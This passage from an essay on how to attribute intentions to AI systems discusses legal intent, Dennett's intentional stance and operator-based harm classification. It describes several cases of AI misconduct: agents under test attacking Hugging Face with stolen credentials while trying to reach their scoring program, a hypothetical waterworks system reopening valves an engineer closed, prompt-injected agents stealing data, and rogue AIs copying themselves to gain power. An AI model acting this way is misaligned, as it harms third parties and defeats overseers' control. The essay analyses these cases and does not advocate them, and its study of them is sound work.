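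In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay argue that the law doesn't have to settle whether an AI system has intentions. They think courts use legal intent to decide which agreements are binding, who is to blame and who bears a risk, and that it has never simply been a description of someone's state of mind. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man who had signed an agreement to sell his farm said he had been joking. The court enforced the sale because his words and conduct reasonably conveyed that he meant it. Courts also convict corporations, which have no minds, and American statutes recognise contracts that software makes without human review.

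Gervais and Nay would therefore let courts treat an AI's actions as intentional for particular purposes, while holding people and companies responsible for them. They support this with experiments in which AI agents kept pursuing a goal after repeated failures and developed negotiating strategies nobody had programmed. They reject making the AI a legal person.

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, whom Gervais and Nay cite as opponents, compare AI programs to agents that have no intentions but create risks. They describe two ways the law already deals with such agents. It can ascribe intentions to them, or it can hold people to a standard of behaviour, usually reasonableness. Under the second method, a court could ask whether a company took reasonable care with its chatbot without considering the chatbot's intentions.

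When the law attributes an intention to an AI to decide who pays, that attribution isn't evidence of what the AI will do next. A court can hold an airline to a discount its chatbot offered without finding that the chatbot wanted to give customers a bargain. An observer who calls an AI malign to warn people about its future conduct needs to base the warning on something other than legal intention.

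The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we can predict what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, an approach he called the *intentional stance*. It is much easier to predict a chess program's next move by supposing that it wants to win than by tracing the electricity through its circuits. This works whether or not the program is conscious.

Suppose an AI system that runs a city's waterworks starts adding a dangerous amount of chlorine. An engineer closes the valve, and the system opens another one. It seems to be pursuing a goal, and anyone who treats it that way will expect it to look for a third valve. It might be aiming for a dangerous dose, or it might be aiming for a safe one while a broken sensor reads too low. If the engineer replaces the sensor and the dose returns to normal, the second explanation predicts the system's behaviour better.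 In that case the system was harmful but not malign in Christiano's sense, and the engineer has learned this without asking whether it feels anything. Formal tests of intention are based on the same idea of changing the circumstances.

Used in this way, a claim about an AI's intentions is a prediction that we can check, and it doesn't require the sentience that Baum and colleagues expect. It doesn't justify blame, however. The engineer would have good reason to switch the system off without yet having any reason to think the system deserved it.

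In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found little sign that they wanted to hurt the company. Of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 wrote in their reasoning that they wanted to access or learn about the program that would score their work, and 21 wrote that they wanted to help their fellow agents. These counts are rough, because METR used AI to classify the reasoning and didn't have time to check the results closely. An AI's written reasoning also may not reveal everything that influenced it. But the agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and one refused to take part because it considered the attack malicious. Another decided not to restart or delete the company's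 machines, though it kept using stolen credentials. If their reasoning is a good guide, most of the agents resembled Knobe's chairman, who knowingly harmed the environment for profit. The attack was malign in its effects on Hugging Face, whether or not METR identified the agents' motives correctly.

### Classifying harm by the operator's intention

Some researchers avoid the question of an AI's intentions by considering those of the operator who deployed it. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, call harm intentional if the operator uses an agent to cause it, and unintentional if the operator didn't seek it. If an operator uses an agent to run a romance scam, the harm is intentional. If a company tells an agent to reduce cancellations, and the agent discovers that making customers feel guilty works and starts harassing them, the harm is unintentional.

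The distinction suits Chocron and colleagues' purpose, which is to trace a harmful agent to the account that runs it. They propose planting distinctive text where the agent will read it and asking the company that hosts the underlying model to search its records for that text. An operator who means no harm has no reason to interfere, but a criminal may rewrite everything the agent reads to remove the planted text. They therefore need to know whether the operator means harm, but not what the agent wants.

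Their category of unintentional harm includes very different cases: a price-checking agent that overwhelms a website because someone configured it badly, an agent that pursues a goal its operator never gave it, and the attack on Hugging Face. It even includes harm that somebody intended. If a criminal hides instructions on a web page, and an honest company's agent reads them and starts stealing data, they count the harm as unintentional because the company didn't want it.

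In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith says that an AI has "gone rogue" when it seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended. This separates a rogue AI from the badly configured price checker, which isn't seeking power. But we can know that an AI has gone rogue without knowing what it wants. Carlsmith points out that power is useful for so many goals that many kinds of advanced agents might have reason to seek it. An AI that wanted to cure a disease and one that wanted to wipe us out might both begin by copying themselves to other computers. An observer who saw only the copying would have good reason to stop either AI, but little evidence about which one it was.
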